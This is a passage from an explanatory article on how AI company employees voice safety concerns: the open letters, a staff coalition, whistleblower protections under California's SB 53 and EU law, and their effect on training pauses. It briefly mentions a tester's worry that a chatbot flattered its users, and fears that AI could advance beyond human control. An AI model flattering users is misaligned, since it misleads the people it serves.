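Wealth can also make leaving easier. Someone who has sold $20 million of shares can afford to lose her salary, while a new employee with a mortgage may not be able to. A stock-market listing helps employees with large shareholdings because they can eventually sell their shares freely. The staff who can best afford the financial risk of speaking out may therefore be those who have been there longest, and they may also have the strongest ties to the company.

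Besides money, concern for their reputation can deter people from speaking out. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which lobbies for AI regulation, told The New York Times that people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming "too alarmist, too extreme". He thought Coxon's post had helped break that silence.

### Speaking as a group

The 13 people who signed the open letter of June 2024, often called the "right to warn" letter, wanted AI companies to lift nondisclosure agreements and let staff raise concerns anonymously, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). They argued that the companies have "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight, and that the public has to rely on insiders while regulation is weak. OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial", and Platformer noted that the company had also created an anonymous hotline. A hotline helps people tell the company about a problem,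 but it doesn't help if the company already knows and has decided to go ahead.

"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, was much bigger and had executives' support. Its signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing progress across the industry, according to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Experts told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that these tools would include ways to verify that rivals were slowing down too.

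The letter did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its head of safety. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter was therefore partly a statement by management to the government. Some signatories did want a slowdown, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

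A copy of the launch-day list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Nearly a quarter of all signatories (267) signed anonymously, which is surprising because their own leaders supported the letter. They may have feared their managers, future employers or hostile strangers, but the list doesn't include their reasons.

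Neither letter included a threat to quit. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff comes closer to collective bargaining. Its aims include stronger safeguards and helping workers "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to The Irish Times. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it two days after Coxon resigned and asked people thinking of leaving to consider "how to use your leverage in staying". In the example above, ten researchers could delay a launch but one could not, so the coalition's influence will depend on how many hard-to-replace people join and whether they would act together.

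### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but a company can take a serious risk with AI without breaking any law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills that gap. It applies to developers of frontier models and protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

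Such an employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the authority to investigate. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The company may not punish her for the report or use a contract to prevent it. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and update them monthly on what the company has done about their reports.

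If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That rule could matter in a dispute like the one between OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired, where the two sides give different reasons for the firings. But the researchers would first have to show that the law covered their warnings.

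SB 53 would probably not have protected Coxon. His job was training models, he posted on social media, and he warned about an industry-wide race rather than a specific danger at Anthropic. SB 53 would also rarely help someone in Ryan Beiermeister's former position at OpenAI who objected to erotica, or a tester who thought a chatbot flattered its users, because those harms don't usually reach the law's threshold.

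European Union law protects more kinds of people. In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act, and since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has also applied to such breaches. The directive protects contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, whatever their role. However, the reporter needs to suspect a breach of EU law, and the protection against retaliation comes from member states' national laws. A researcher employed in San Francisco can report to the AI Office, but if she is fired for it, she probably can't use those laws to get her job back.

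### Did any of it change a decision?

The clearest success came when OpenAI withdrew its exit terms, within days of press coverage that depended on people who had left. The withdrawal made it easier to criticise OpenAI's decisions about models but didn't change those decisions. Threats to quit have arguably achieved more, since they brought Altman back and, by The New Yorker's account, helped end an early plan to make countries compete to fund OpenAI.

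The evidence that the July letter caused the training pauses is thin. In her September article, Nolan mentioned the letter and then wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused training "partly in response to this", where "this" could mean the letter or the wider alarm. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause, and the company first stopped some research before the letter came out. The letter might have influenced the later pause in August. But on 28 August, a month after OpenAI's chief scientist signed the letter, the company began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra.

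Executives also acted soon after Coxon resigned. Employees urged them to pause, Altman told staff that OpenAI would slow down alongside its rivals, and on the Saturday Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. The pressure may have affected the timing or wording. But Amodei had signed the July letter, and in June Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause, so he hadn't changed his mind that week. Drafts of the essay or minutes of the executives' meetings from before 8 September would help show what difference the resignation made.

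Politicians responded to Coxon more visibly than the companies did. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". If Congress passed such a bill, the slowdown would also apply to American competitors, which the objectors could not achieve from inside the companies.
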